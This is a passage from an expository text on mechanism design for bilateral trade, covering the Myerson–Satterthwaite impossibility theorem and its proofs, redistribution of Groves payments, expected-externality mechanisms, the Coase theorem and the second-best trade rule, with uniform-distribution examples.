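In the last row, the buyer always pays 2 and the seller always receives 1, so the mediator makes a profit of 1. The two do not need a mediator here, since they could always trade at a fixed price of 1.5. In general, the mediator's profit is b_min − s_max when every possible buyer value exceeds every possible seller value. If every possible seller value exceeds every possible buyer value, trade is never efficient and no money changes hands.

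### What redistribution can do

Economists have worked extensively on reducing the imbalance of Groves mechanisms, mostly where they run a surplus. For example, Drexl and Kleiner's *Optimal private good allocation* (2015) compares dominant-strategy mechanisms by the agents' gains minus any money that leaves the group.

Guo and colleagues describe every Groves mechanism as the pivot mechanism plus a rebate to each agent that depends only on the others' reports. One such rebate, due to Bailey and Cavallo, gives agent i one nth of the smallest pivot revenue that any report from agent i could have produced, given the others' reports. The rebates never total more than the mediator has collected.

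Suppose n people have equal claims to a single good. Under the pivot mechanism, the mediator collects the second-highest value. The mediator then returns one nth of the third-highest value to each of the two people with the highest values, and one nth of the second-highest value to everyone else. The mediator keeps the rest, which is 2/n times the gap between the second- and third-highest values. With ten people whose values are independent and uniform on [0,1], the mediator collects about 0.82 on average and keeps about 0.02.

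With two people, this rule returns nothing, because either could have reduced the revenue to zero by reporting a value of zero. Redistribution can also fail in larger groups. For projects with equal cost shares, like the playground, Guo and colleagues prove that if a Groves mechanism never runs a deficit and leaves the group better off than the pivot mechanism in some cases, it must leave the group worse off in others.

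When a seller owns the good, there is no surplus to return. The mediator needs to collect more money through negative rebates, but voluntary participation limits these. In the uniform example, a buyer with value 0 never gains from trade and so receives only h_B(s), which must average at least zero. Likewise, a seller with value 1 receives only h_S(b), which must also average at least zero. These terms can therefore shift losses between pairs of values but cannot reduce the expected deficit below 1/6.

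Le and colleagues use this freedom to limit the largest loss. They start from the pivot payments and add two charges, which apply whether or not trade occurs:

- The buyer pays max(1/2 − s, 0), which is what the seller would gain by selling at a price of 1/2, and gets back 1/8.
- The seller pays max(b − 1/2, 0), which is what the buyer would gain by buying at that price, and gets back 1/8.

Each charge averages 1/8, the same as the refund, so the average deficit is still 1/6. For the trade with values 0.3 and 0.8, the buyer now pays 0.375 and the seller receives 0.625, which halves the deficit to 0.25. When the values are 0 and 1, the deficit falls from 1 to 0.25, which is now the maximum. But the mediator now also loses 0.25 when the seller's value is 0.8 and the buyer's is 0.3, because each collects a refund without trading.

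The scheme is individually rational at the interim stage but not ex post, because some traders lose money. For example, a buyer with value 0.1 who meets a seller with value 0.2 pays 0.175 and gets nothing.

In the uniform example, no efficient dominant-strategy mechanism with interim participation can keep its maximum deficit below 1/4. The pairs in which b = 1 − s are enough to show this. As s runs evenly from 0 to 1, b runs evenly from 1 to 0, so h_B(s) and h_S(b) still average at least zero over these pairs. The gain, max(1 − 2s, 0), averages 1/4. The average deficit over these pairs is therefore at least 1/4, and the maximum deficit cannot be lower than this average.

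The ceiling also limits what the traders can extract by colluding. Under the original pivot payments, a seller who reports 0 and a buyer who reports 1 can together take 1 from the mediator, whatever the good is worth to them. Under the revised payments they can take at most 1/4, because the ceiling applies to every pair of reports, honest or not.

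## The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem and its proof

By 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had shown that Bayesian mechanisms can be efficient and balance the budget if participation is compulsory. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, in general, no mechanism can do both for a buyer and a seller who are each free to refuse to participate.

### The statement

The theorem uses the model from the first section, with independent values, continuous and strictly positive densities, and risk-neutral traders whose utility is linear in money. It also assumes that the interiors of the two value intervals overlap (b_min < s_max and s_min < b_max), so either trader might value the good more.

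Under these assumptions, no mechanism can be all of efficient, Bayesian incentive compatible, interim individually rational and free of outside subsidy. A mechanism can have any three of these properties. A posted price is not efficient, Groves payments need a subsidy, and the mechanisms of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet may need compulsory participation. If the buyer and seller told the truth without any incentive to do so, a price halfway between their values would have the other three properties.

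In the main model of the 1983 paper, the buyer pays the seller directly, so the budget balances exactly. The paper later adds a broker who can gain or lose money, and the result still holds if the broker doesn't lose money on average. The theorem therefore applies even under weak ex ante balance, the least demanding of the four budget conditions.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Eric Maskin had already proved a closely related result for public goods, but their method required the efficient decision to change smoothly with people's values. A single good is either traded or not, so Myerson and Satterthwaite adapted techniques Myerson had developed for auctions.

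### From honest reports to information rents

For a buyer with value b, let X_B(b) be the probability of trade and U_B(b) the expected gain, both averaged over the seller's values. For a seller with value s, let X_S(s) and U_S(s) be the corresponding averages over the buyer's values.

Take two possible buyer values, b and r, with b the higher. A buyer with value b can always imitate one with value r. The imitator trades equally often and pays the same on average, but each trade is worth b − r more. Honesty must be at least as good as this, so

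U_B(b) ≥ U_B(r) + (b − r)X_B(r).

A buyer with value r can likewise imitate one with value b, and each trade is then worth b − r less. Combining the two conditions gives

(b − r)X_B(r) ≤ U_B(b) − U_B(r) ≤ (b − r)X_B(b).

The outer terms imply that X_B(r) ≤ X_B(b), so buyers with higher values must trade at least as often as buyers with lower ones. By the same argument, sellers with higher values must trade no more often than sellers with lower ones.

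Now divide by b − r and let r approach b. Because X_B never decreases, it can jump at only a few isolated or countably many points. Everywhere else the two bounds meet, and U_B rises at the rate X_B(b). Adding up these increases from the bottom of the buyer's range, and doing the same from the top of the seller's, gives the envelope formula:

U_B(b) = U_B(b_min) + ∫ X_B(t) dt, with t running from b_min to b,

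U_S(s) = U_S(s_max) + ∫ X_S(t) dt, with t running from s to s_max.

The payments do not appear in these formulas, so the trade rule determines every type's expected gain up to the two constants U_B(b_min) and U_S(s_max), which are the expected gains of the worst-off types. The integrals are the information rents. For example, the posted price of 1/2 and its prepaid variant have the same trade rule, and both give the worst-off types an expected gain of zero. A buyer with value 0.9 trades half the time and expects to gain 0.2 under either mechanism, although the payments differ.

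### Virtual values and the budget

We now average the rents over all types. The chance of trade at value t adds to the rent of every buyer with a value above t, and a buyer's value is above t with probability 1 − F_B(t). The buyer's average rent is therefore ∫ X_B(t)(1 − F_B(t)) dt. For the seller, types below t benefit, so the average rent is ∫ X_S(t)F_S(t) dt.

Whatever trade creates goes to the buyer, the seller or the mediator. The mediator's expected profit is therefore E[(b − s)x(s,b)] minus the two traders' expected gains. Substituting the average rents and moving the two constants to the left gives the identity at the centre of the proof:

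mediator's profit + U_B(b_min) + U_S(s_max) = E[(φ_B(b) − φ_S(s))·x(s,b)],

where

φ_B(b) = b − (1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b) and φ_S(s) = s + F_S(s)/f_S(s),

and f_B and f_S are the densities. The first is the buyer's virtual value and the second is the seller's virtual cost, the names that Shi, Liu and Wan (2026), in *Sample Complexity of the Second-Best Bilateral Trade*, also use.

Suppose the mediator makes trade slightly more likely for buyers with values near b. Each extra trade is worth b to the buyer, but buyers with higher values would now gain more by imitating these buyers, so the mediator has to leave them more rent. The virtual value φ_B(b) is b minus this extra rent per additional trade. In the uniform example, φ_B(b) = 2b − 1 and the virtual cost is φ_S(s) = 2s. A trade between a seller with value 0.4 and a buyer with value 0.8 creates a gain of 0.4, but the virtual value is 0.6 and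 the virtual cost is 0.8, so allowing this trade worsens the mediator's budget by 0.2.

Voluntary participation requires both constants to be at least zero, and without a subsidy the mediator's profit must also be at least zero. The right-hand side of the identity must therefore be at least zero, which is the budget inequality.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also prove the converse. Suppose the budget inequality holds and the probability of trade, averaged over the other trader's value, never falls as b rises and never rises as s rises. Then some payments balance the budget and make both traders willing to participate and report truthfully. These payments can be found by setting U_B(b_min) to zero, computing the buyer's average payment at each value from the envelope formula, and giving the seller everything the buyer pays. One can therefore test a trade rule without designing any payments.

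In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) extend this test to arbitrary independent distributions on a bounded range, including those with no density. They state the budget inequality directly in terms of average rents because virtual values may be undefined without a density.

### Efficient trade fails the test

Under the efficient rule, a buyer with value b trades whenever the seller's value is lower, so X_B(b) = F_S(b). Likewise, X_S(s) = 1 − F_B(s). Since X_B is nondecreasing and X_S is nonincreasing, the monotonicity conditions hold, and only the budget inequality can fail.

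Both average rents are now integrals of the same expression, F_S(t)(1 − F_B(t)), with the buyer's taken over the buyer's range and the seller's over the seller's range. The gains from trade are the integral of this expression over all prices from s_min to b_max, as McAfee (2007) shows in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*. The reasoning is the same as for the Groves deficit, except for the range of integration.

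Since the two ranges overlap, together they cover every price from s_min to b_max. Adding the two rents counts the overlap twice, while the gains count it only once. (Any part of either range outside these limits adds nothing, because the integrand is zero there.) The rents therefore exceed the gains by the integral over the overlap, and the identity becomes

mediator's profit + U_B(b_min) + U_S(s_max) = −∫ F_S(t)(1 − F_B(t)) dt, with t running from b_min to s_max.

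For any t inside the overlap, there is some chance that the seller's value is below t and some chance that the buyer's is above it, so the integral is positive. At least one term on the left must then be negative. Either the mediator loses money on average, or some type of trader expects to lose by taking part, which proves the theorem. Myerson and Satterthwaite reach the same expression by integrating the virtual values directly.

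The integral is also the minimum subsidy. If neither worst-off type may lose, the mediator's expected loss is at least the integral, and equals it when both types gain nothing. Myerson and Satterthwaite first derive this minimum for a lump sum paid whatever the traders report. They then show that a subsidy that depends on the reports cannot be smaller on average, because the identity contains only the mediator's average profit. The Groves payments of the previous section cost this amount, and a second proof of the theorem starts from that fact.

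In the uniform example, each trader's average rent equals the entire gains from trade, 1/6, so the two rents total 1/3 and the minimum subsidy is 1/6. If the buyer's value is instead uniform on [0.5,1.5], the gains are 0.521 and each trader's average rent is 0.396. The gains would cover either rent alone, but the two rents together exceed the gains by 0.271.

### The average gap between the traders

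In the uniform example, the virtual value minus the virtual cost is 2(b − s − 1/2). The budget inequality therefore requires that, among the pairs who trade, the buyer's value exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average. Under efficient trade the average gap is only 1/3, because many of the trades create very little surplus.

This requirement applies only to the average gap, so trades with small gaps can still occur. With a posted price of 1/2, a seller with value 0.49 trades with a buyer with value 0.51, and larger gaps in other trades raise the average to 1/2. The average is the same if the seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A seller with value s does best to ask (1 + s)/2, which turns away some buyers who value the good more than the seller does. Both procedures balance the budget exactly and give the worst-off types no gain, so the left-hand side of the identity is zero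 and the average gap must be 1/2.

When the average gap is below 1/2, the identity also gives the amount of outside money the mechanism needs. The subsidized scheme from the first section paid the seller 3/4 and charged the buyer 1/4. Trade occurred with probability 9/16, and the average gap was 1/4. The identity therefore gives an expected loss of 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) × 9/16 = 9/32, which matches the earlier calculation.

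### Why honesty costs so much

Suppose again that the price is halfway between the two reports. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, a Nobel Prize explanation for the general public, uses the example of Erika, who might sell her piano to Peter. If Erika slightly overstates what the piano is worth to her, she gets a higher price in almost every trade. She loses only the trades in which Peter's bid is barely above her true value, and those would have earned her almost nothing.

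Suppose values are uniform on [0,1], Peter is honest, and the piano is worth 0.4 to Erika. If she claims 0.5, the price rises by 0.05 in the half of cases where they still trade, so she gains 0.025 on average. She also loses some trades, but this lowers her average gain by only 0.0025. Peter has the same incentive to understate his value.

A mechanism can remove the incentive to misreport only if each trader gets at least as much from honesty as from imitating a neighbouring type. The neighbouring type also needs a reason to be honest, so the rents build up from one type to the next. A buyer with a high value must therefore receive enough to offset the gains, at every step below that value, from posing as a buyer with a slightly lower one.

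Efficient trade makes these rents especially large, because even buyers who report low values and sellers who report high costs trade fairly often. In the uniform example, a buyer who reports a value of 0.5 still gets the good half the time, so buyers with higher values have a lot to gain by reporting 0.5. A mechanism could reduce the rents by refusing to trade with buyers who report low values, but some of those trades are efficient. As McAfee explains, the size of the rents depends on how much trade the private information can influence. When all efficient trade takes place, the two traders' rents together exceed the gains from trade available to fund them.

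### What the theorem does not imply

The theorem implies only that some efficient trades will fail or happen late. Traders can still capture most of the gains. In the uniform example, a posted price of 1/2 secures three quarters of them. McAfee notes that in Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere's work on bargaining over time, the traders can eventually complete every efficient trade. But delay reduces the value of trade, so they do no better overall than the 1983 limit allows. In the proof, a trade that delay has made worth only 80 percent as much to both sides has the same effect as an immediate trade with probability 0.8.

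The theorem does not cover every distribution. When the two ranges do not overlap, efficient trade needs no subsidy. Gaps between possible values can also make efficient trade possible, as Myerson and Satterthwaite show with an example in which each trader has only two possible values. But they note that adding even a very small positive density throughout the overlapping intervals makes efficiency impossible again. Where the theorem applies, it rules out only exact efficiency, and a mechanism may still come very close.

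By the revelation principle, no bargaining procedure can secure all efficient trades without a subsidy if the traders are free to refuse. When a sale fails after a take-it-or-leave-it offer, more rounds, a neutral mediator or sealed bids might have helped in that case, but each is subject to the same limit, so it is a mistake to blame the particular procedure.

### Private bargaining and the Coase theorem

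In 1960, Ronald Coase argued that without transaction costs, people who can freely trade property rights will reach an efficient outcome, whoever owns the rights at the start. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, reports that some economists draw strong conclusions from this about how far governments should intervene, while others regard it as a tautology.

If "transaction costs" means only legal fees, paperwork and the effort of meeting, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that Coase's claim is false when values are private, because bargaining can fail even without these costs. If the term covers anything that prevents an efficient deal, the claim still holds, but we cannot use it to predict whether two particular people will reach one. Myerson treats the incentive constraints themselves as a source of transaction costs, which makes it possible to calculate how large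 the costs are and how they depend on ownership.

In his example from the first section, where the good is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer, no incentive-compatible plan that both would join can secure every beneficial trade. The best such plan loses a beneficial trade with probability 1/12. If the buyer owned the good at the start instead, a fixed price of $50 would be fully efficient, since the good should then change hands only when it is worth $20 to its owner and $80 to the other person.

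When the theorem's assumptions hold, switching the owner cannot achieve full efficiency, because the two people's ranges of values still overlap. But it can greatly reduce the subsidy needed for efficient trade. Suppose one person's value is uniform on [0,1] and the other's is uniform on [0.5,1.5]. The minimum subsidy is 0.271 if the first person owns the good, but only 0.021 if the second does, because the good then usually starts with the person who values it more. Initial ownership therefore affects efficiency as well as who ends up richer.

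Ownership also matters when the traders can divide the good. *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (2002) extends the theorem to that case and finds that, with quadratic utility, every equilibrium is inefficient and the expected amount of trade is biased towards what each side initially owned. *An experimental study of the effect of private information in the Coase theorem* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) found significantly more inefficiency in the laboratory when information was private.

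A government official who does not know the two values, has no public money to spend and must respect both traders' right to refuse faces the same budget inequality as a private mediator, so the theorem does not show that a government would do better. A government can improve on the best private mechanism by paying a subsidy or making participation compulsory, but someone must bear the cost. In the uniform example, the subsidy would cost taxpayers as much on average as the total gains from trade.

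## The exchange between the budget and participation

The proof of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem ends with an equation that holds for every efficient, Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism:

expected budget surplus + U_B(b_min) + U_S(s_max) = −K.

Here K is the minimum subsidy, and U_B(b_min) and U_S(s_max) are the expected gains of the worst-off types. In the uniform example, the three terms always add up to −1/6.

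A designer who insists on efficient trade can therefore shift the shortfall between the budget and the traders but cannot reduce it. If the mediator charges the buyer a flat fee of 0.01, the budget improves by 0.01 and every buyer, including the worst-off, loses 0.01. Honesty stays optimal because the fee doesn't depend on any report. No other payment rule improves on this one-for-one exchange, because efficient trade fixes how each trader's expected gain changes with their value (the envelope formula), so payments can change only the starting level of that gain.

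### The expected-externality mechanism

When the seller owns the good, the mediator covers the whole shortfall under pivot payments. Under the expected-externality mechanism, the traders cover it instead. Krishna and Perry credit this mechanism to Kenneth Arrow and, independently, to d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet balance the budget under a compatibility condition on the agents' beliefs about each other. With two agents, this condition amounts to independence, according to d'Aspremont and Crémer (2024) in *Bayesian implementation, efficiency, and independence classes*.

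A Groves payment depends on both reports, so if the seller had to fund the buyer's payment, the seller could reduce it by lying. The expected-externality mechanism pays each trader the average effect of their report on the other trader, calculated from the known distributions. That average depends only on the trader's own report, so the other trader can fund the payment but cannot influence it.

In the uniform example, a buyer who reports b trades with probability b, and the sellers they trade with have an average value of b/2. A seller who reports s trades with probability 1 − s, with buyers whose average value is (1 + s)/2. The buyer makes two payments to the seller:

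1. b²/2, the average cost to sellers of the trades that a report of b brings about;
2. (1 − s²)/2, the average worth to buyers of the trades that a report of s brings about.

A buyer with value b who reports r expects br − r²/2 from the trade and the first payment together. The second payment costs the buyer 1/3 on average whatever r is, so the best report is r = b. A seller with value s who reports r expects (1 − r²)/2 − s(1 − r), plus a constant, which is largest at r = s.

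Each of the n agents receives the total value that the others are expected to get from the decision, given that agent's report. Each agent also pays 1/(n − 1) of what each of the others receives, so the payments add up to zero whatever the agents report.

In the two-trader version, all the money goes from the buyer to the seller, so the budget balances exactly. But the terms are lopsided. A buyer with value b expects to gain b²/2 − 1/3, and a seller with value s expects to gain (1 − s)²/2 + 1/6. A lump sum of 1/4 from the seller back to the buyer splits the burden equally. The buyer then pays

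p(s,b) = 1/4 + (b² − s²)/2,

and the expected gains are b²/2 − 1/12 for the buyer and (1 − s)²/2 − 1/12 for the seller. Buyers with values below √(1/6), or about 0.41, expect to lose, and so do sellers with values above about 0.59.

Individual cases can look strange:

| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Trade? | Buyer pays seller | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.525 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
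| 0.5 | 0.2 | No | 0.145 | −0.145 | 0.145 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | No | −0.025 | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| 0.9 | 1 | Yes | 0.345 | 0.655 | −0.555 |

In the last row, a seller gives up a good worth 0.9 for 0.345. The seller could have kept the good by claiming a value of 1, but the expected loss from that report is 0.083, compared with 0.078 from an honest one. Reporting honestly is therefore better than claiming 1, but not participating would be better than either.

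We can use the identity to compare this mechanism with the two pivot mechanisms, one for a good the seller owns and one for a good that is common property. We measure all gains relative to the seller keeping the good and paying nothing.

| Mechanism | Expected budget surplus | Gain of worst-off buyer | Gain of worst-off seller | Sum of worst-off gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot, seller owns the good | −1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
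| Expected externality, equal split | 0 | −1/12 | −1/12 | −1/6 |
| Pivot, good is common property | 1/3 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

In each row, the budget surplus and the sum of the worst-off gains add up to −1/6. All three mechanisms produce the same trades but differ in who bears the shortfall. The third transfers a further 1/3 from the seller to the mediator.

Unlike the pivot mechanisms, the expected-externality mechanism induces truthful reports only if the mediator and the traders agree on the distributions and neither trader learns anything more about the other. A buyer with value 0.8 who found out that the seller's value was 0.3 would report just above 0.3 and pay about 0.25 instead of 0.525.

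### A shorter proof

A buyer who knows b but not s has an expected payoff of b²/2, b²/2 − 1/12 and b²/2 under the three mechanisms respectively, so they differ only by a lump sum. Williams (1999) proves in *A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms* that, more generally, every efficient and Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism gives agents who know only their own information the same expected payoffs as some Groves mechanism.

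For two traders, this follows from the envelope formula, because adding a constant to a Groves payment gives another Groves payment. The Groves counterpart of the expected-externality mechanism is the ownership pivot mechanism with a fee of 1/12 for each trader. It makes honesty a dominant strategy but balances the budget only on average. If the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.8, the mediator loses 1/3. If there is no trade, the mediator keeps both fees, a total of 1/6.

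The equivalence gives a second proof of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, with no virtual values.

1. Take any mechanism that is efficient, Bayesian incentive compatible and interim individually rational. Some Groves mechanism gives every type the same expected gain. It produces the same trades, so its expected budget is also the same.
2. On average, this Groves mechanism is the pivot mechanism in which the buyer pays max(s, b_min) and the seller receives min(b, s_max) when they trade, plus a lump sum for each trader.
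3. Without the lump sums, the worst-off types gain exactly zero. They are willing to take part, so neither lump sum can be a charge.
4. When the ranges overlap, these pivot payments already lose money on average, as shown earlier.
5. Lump sums paid to the traders can only add to this loss, so the mechanism runs a deficit.

Krishna and Perry give essentially this proof for values between 0 and 1, and describe Williams's proof as closely related. They also conclude more generally that, among all efficient mechanisms that agents join voluntarily, the pivot mechanism with the largest acceptable fees collects the most from each agent on average. Requiring only that honesty be each agent's best choice on average therefore raises no extra money, even though it allows many more payment schemes.

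The equivalence did not at first cover a single indivisible good. In *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proved that each agent's average payment must equal the average value of the decision to the others, minus a constant. But they assumed that the efficient decision changes smoothly with agents' types, whereas a trade either happens or doesn't. Williams did not require a smooth mechanism but still assumed that expected payoffs were differentiable at the honest report.

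Krishna and Perry need neither assumption. For a given report r, a buyer's expected gain is a straight line in their true value b, with slope X_B(r). An honest buyer's gain at each b is the highest of these lines, so it is convex in b. It therefore has a slope almost everywhere, which is all the envelope formula requires. The same reasoning works along the straight line between any two types, so the result also covers agents who care about many outcomes.

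The set of possible types must contain that line, though. Krishna and Perry give an auction in which the first bidder's value is uniform on [0,3] and the second's is uniform on [0,1] ∪ [2,3]. The auctioneer can run a second-price auction and charge the second bidder an extra 1/6 for reporting 2 or more, win or lose. A bidder with value 2 is indifferent between paying this fee and claiming a value of 1. Truthful reporting still maximizes expected payoffs, but only some types pay the fee, so payoffs with and without it no longer differ by a constant.

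### When all the conditions can hold

Makowski and Mezzetti (1994), in *Bayesian and Weakly Robust First Best Mechanisms*, turn the argument into a test for any number of agents. Every agent receives the total gains from trade, which makes honesty optimal but creates a large deficit. Each agent then pays the largest fee that does not distort their report and that every type would still accept. Efficiency, voluntary participation and a balanced budget are compatible exactly when these fees cover the deficit. Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, credit Krishna and Perry, and also Williams, with extending the test to agents whose private information has several dimensions.

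With two traders, the deficit before fees again equals the first-best gains from trade. The mediator cannot tell whether a trader is the type with the least to gain, so the buyer's fee cannot exceed the expected gain of a buyer with value b_min, and the seller's fee cannot exceed the expected gain of a seller with value s_max. In the next table, the seller's value is uniform on [0,1].

| Buyer's value uniform on | Deficit before fees | Largest buyer's fee | Largest seller's fee | Budget after fees |
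|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.167 | 0 | 0 | −0.167 |
| [0.5, 1.5] | 0.521 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.271 |
| [0.9, 1.9] | 0.900 | 0.405 | 0.405 | −0.090 |
| [1, 2] | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| [2, 3] | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

In the first row, a buyer with value 0 and a seller with value 1 never gain from trade, so the mediator cannot charge any fees. As the buyer's range moves up, even the lowest-value buyer and the highest-value seller can gain from trade, and the fees eventually become large enough to cover the deficit.

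If the fees fall short, the second proof shows that no other efficient mechanism can do better. If they are sufficient, we still need a mechanism that balances the budget exactly, and Krishna and Perry construct one. They start from the expected-externality mechanism, which balances the budget but may leave some types worse off. By payoff equivalence, each agent's expected gain in this mechanism differs only by a constant from their expected gain in the pivot mechanism with the largest fees. Lump sums bring every agent except one to their pivot gain, and the remaining agent funds them. This agent ends up with their own pivot gain plus the pivot mechanism's expected surplus. If that surplus is not negative, nobody expects to lose.

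The good that nobody owns passes the test. In the uniform example, the pivot mechanism collects 1/3 on average, and the expected-externality mechanism divides this revenue between the two agents. The agent with the higher value v gets the good and pays (v² − w²)/2 to the agent with the lower value w. With values 0.8 and 0.3, the payment is 0.275. An agent with any value x expects a gain of x²/2 + 1/6, which is 1/6 more than under the pivot mechanism, so both agents prefer to take part.

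This is also what the buyer pays in bilateral trade, apart from the lump sum of 1/4. Private ownership differs from common property only in what the seller could have had by refusing. A seller with value 1 would need a lump sum of at least 1/3 to give up an owner's rights on these terms, but a buyer with value 0 would pay at most 1/6. The minimum subsidy is the difference, 1/6. For several identical assets, Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, finds that efficient trade is possible when ownership is dispersed but never when it is concentrated.

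Public projects can fail the test too. The playground costs 120 and is worth 70 to Ana, 60 to Ben and 5 to Carla. Suppose now that anyone may refuse to contribute and that, for all the mediator knows, any of them might value it at zero. The largest voluntary charge on Ana is the part of the cost that the others' values do not cover, 120 − 65 = 55. Ben's is 45, and Carla's is zero because the other two values already exceed the cost. The mediator collects 100 and is 20 short. Krishna and Perry prove that in such cases no efficient and voluntary mechanism can always cover the cost, provided there is some chance that building is strictly better than not building. Kosenok and Severinov cite a harsher result by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite, that the probability of providing the public good goes to zero as the number of agents grows.

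d’Aspremont and Crémer express the test in terms of how much the surplus varies. For each agent, they compare the average surplus with the expected surplus when that agent has their least favourable type. The average surplus must be at least the sum of these differences. In the uniform example, the average is 1/6, but a buyer with value 0 or a seller with value 1 makes it zero. Each difference is therefore 1/6, and together they come to 1/3.

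d’Aspremont and Crémer illustrate the problem with a project that needs everyone's consent and brings each person the same small benefit. Each person also has a private outside option, worth nothing on average. The project looks worthwhile on average, but anyone can claim to have the best possible outside option. It can go ahead only if the total benefit covers the sum of everyone's best options, which may be far larger than the average. An outside subsidy helps one for one, since it adds to the surplus without making it more variable.

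### Signing before the values are known

A trader who does not yet know their own value cares about the average gain over all types, including the worst-off. In the expected-externality mechanism with an equal split, the average buyer gains 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12, and so does the average seller. Both will therefore accept these terms if they sign a binding contract before either learns their value. They then make every efficient trade without a subsidy, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to them.

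As d'Aspremont and Crémer explain, any decision rule that is feasible with compulsory participation is also feasible with ex ante participation, as long as the expected total value is at least what the agents could expect elsewhere. Ex ante, agents decide whether to participate before learning their values, and lump sums agreed at signing can make each of them willing to do so. In the uniform example, under the original terms without the transfer of 1/4, a buyer would sign if the seller initially paid at least 1/6, and a seller would pay up to 1/3, so they can agree on any payment in that range. After they learn their values, a buyer with value 0 needs at least 1/3 and a seller with value 1 offers at most 1/6, so no payment satisfies both.

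The contract has to bind the traders even after they learn their own values. With an equal split, about 41 percent of buyers and 41 percent of sellers then expect to lose, and in about 65 percent of cases at least one trader would rather withdraw. A withdrawal penalty of 1/12 for each trader keeps everyone in, because no type expects to lose more than that. The contract can also let the seller withdraw freely and set a penalty of 1/6 for the buyer, if the lump sum changes so that no seller expects to lose. In every version, the two penalties must add up to at least the minimum subsidy.

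Advance contracts suit firms that plan ahead, such as a manufacturer and a supplier who agree on terms before either knows next year's costs. They help little when two strangers meet because one already wants to sell a house.

### Balancing the budget on average or every time

Under interim participation and Bayesian incentives, the choice of budget condition does not affect whether efficient trade is possible. The next table compares this case with several other combinations of conditions in the uniform example.

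| Honesty | Participation | Budget | Is efficient trade possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategy | Ex post | Average subsidy of 1/6 | Yes, with ownership pivot payments |
| Bayesian | Interim | Weak, ex ante | No |
| Bayesian | Ex ante | Strong, ex post | Yes, with expected externalities |
| Dominant strategy | Ex ante | Strong, ex ante | Yes, with pivot payments and fees of 1/12 |
| Dominant strategy | Compulsory | Strong, ex post | No |

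With the subsidy of 1/6 in the first row, no trader ever loses, and honesty is optimal whatever the other trader reports. Both conditions are stricter than the theorem's. Makowski and Mezzetti also characterize when both can be met without a subsidy, if the budget has to balance only on average. In bilateral trade, this is possible in the same cases as for Bayesian honesty and interim participation, because the pivot payments that raise the most money already satisfy the stricter conditions.

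The third and fourth rows differ in how they balance the budget, but they give every type the same expected gain. To get from the fourth to the third, we can use the conversion from the first section, p(s,b) = P_B(b) + P_S(s) − E[P_S(s)]. Under pivot payments with fees of 1/12,

- the buyer pays P_B(b) = b²/2 + 1/12 on average;
- the seller receives P_S(s) = (1 − s²)/2 − 1/12 on average;
- averaging P_S(s) over all sellers gives 1/4.

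The transfer is therefore 1/4 + (b² − s²)/2, which is the expected-externality payment from before. The conversion works only if the values are independent. If a high s were more likely when b is high, the added terms would no longer cancel for every buyer, and some buyers might prefer to lie.

When the original mechanism has a surplus, the conversion also determines who gets it. Suppose the buyer's value is uniform on [2,3] and the seller's on [0,1]. The pivot mechanism with the largest fees then charges the buyer 2 and pays the seller 1. The formula above gives a price of 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the seller gets the whole surplus. Liu and colleagues subtract the buyer's average payment instead of the seller's, which gives a price of 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so the buyer gets it. Any mixture of the two also balances the budget exactly.

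D'Aspremont and Crémer show that with compulsory participation, the total can be any sum, not only zero, as long as it does not vary with the agents' reports. The mediator collects or pays out this sum by dividing it equally among the agents.

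## The most trade that the constraints allow

If the traders may refuse to participate and no outsider subsidizes the mechanism, some efficient trades must fail, but the designer can choose which. A designer who chooses optimally achieves the second best, which is the largest expected gains from trade possible under Bayesian incentive compatibility, interim individual rationality and budget balance. Myerson and Satterthwaite solved this problem in the same paper as their impossibility theorem.

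### Putting a price on the budget

The designer chooses a trade rule x(s,b) to maximize the expected gains,

E[(b − s)·x(s,b)],

subject to the budget inequality,

E[(φ_B(b) − φ_S(s))·x(s,b)] ≥ 0.

We also need the monotonicity condition from the theorem's proof, that keener traders trade at least as often. It often holds without being imposed, so we can ignore it at first.

Allowing a seller with value s to trade with a buyer with value b adds b − s to the gains. It also adds φ_B(b) − φ_S(s) to the budget, and this amount is often negative. To weigh the two effects against each other, the designer needs a price for budget money. Let λ, the Lagrange multiplier, be the amount of gains that the designer would give up for one more unit of budget. The designer then maximizes

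E[((b − s) + λ(φ_B(b) − φ_S(s)))·x(s,b)].

The designer can now decide on each pair of values separately, and should allow the trade whenever the expression multiplying x is positive. If we divide that expression by 1 + λ and write α for λ/(1 + λ), the condition for trade becomes

b − α(1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b) > s + αF_S(s)/f_S(s).

The left side is a partly adjusted virtual value and the right side a partly adjusted virtual cost. The weight α sets how much of each trader's information rent the designer counts as a cost. Trade is efficient when α is 0, and when α is 1 the rule compares the full virtual value with the full virtual cost.

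The last step is to choose α. Raising α removes only trades that cost the budget money, so the budget improves. At α = 0 the budget is in deficit, by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. At α = 1 only trades that add to the budget remain, so the budget balances exactly at some α in between.

No other rule that satisfies the budget inequality has higher expected gains than this one. Any such rule scores at least its own expected gains on the combined objective, because λ times its budget is not negative. Our rule maximizes that objective, so no rival can score higher. Since our rule's budget is exactly zero, its score equals its expected gains, and the rival's gains cannot exceed them.

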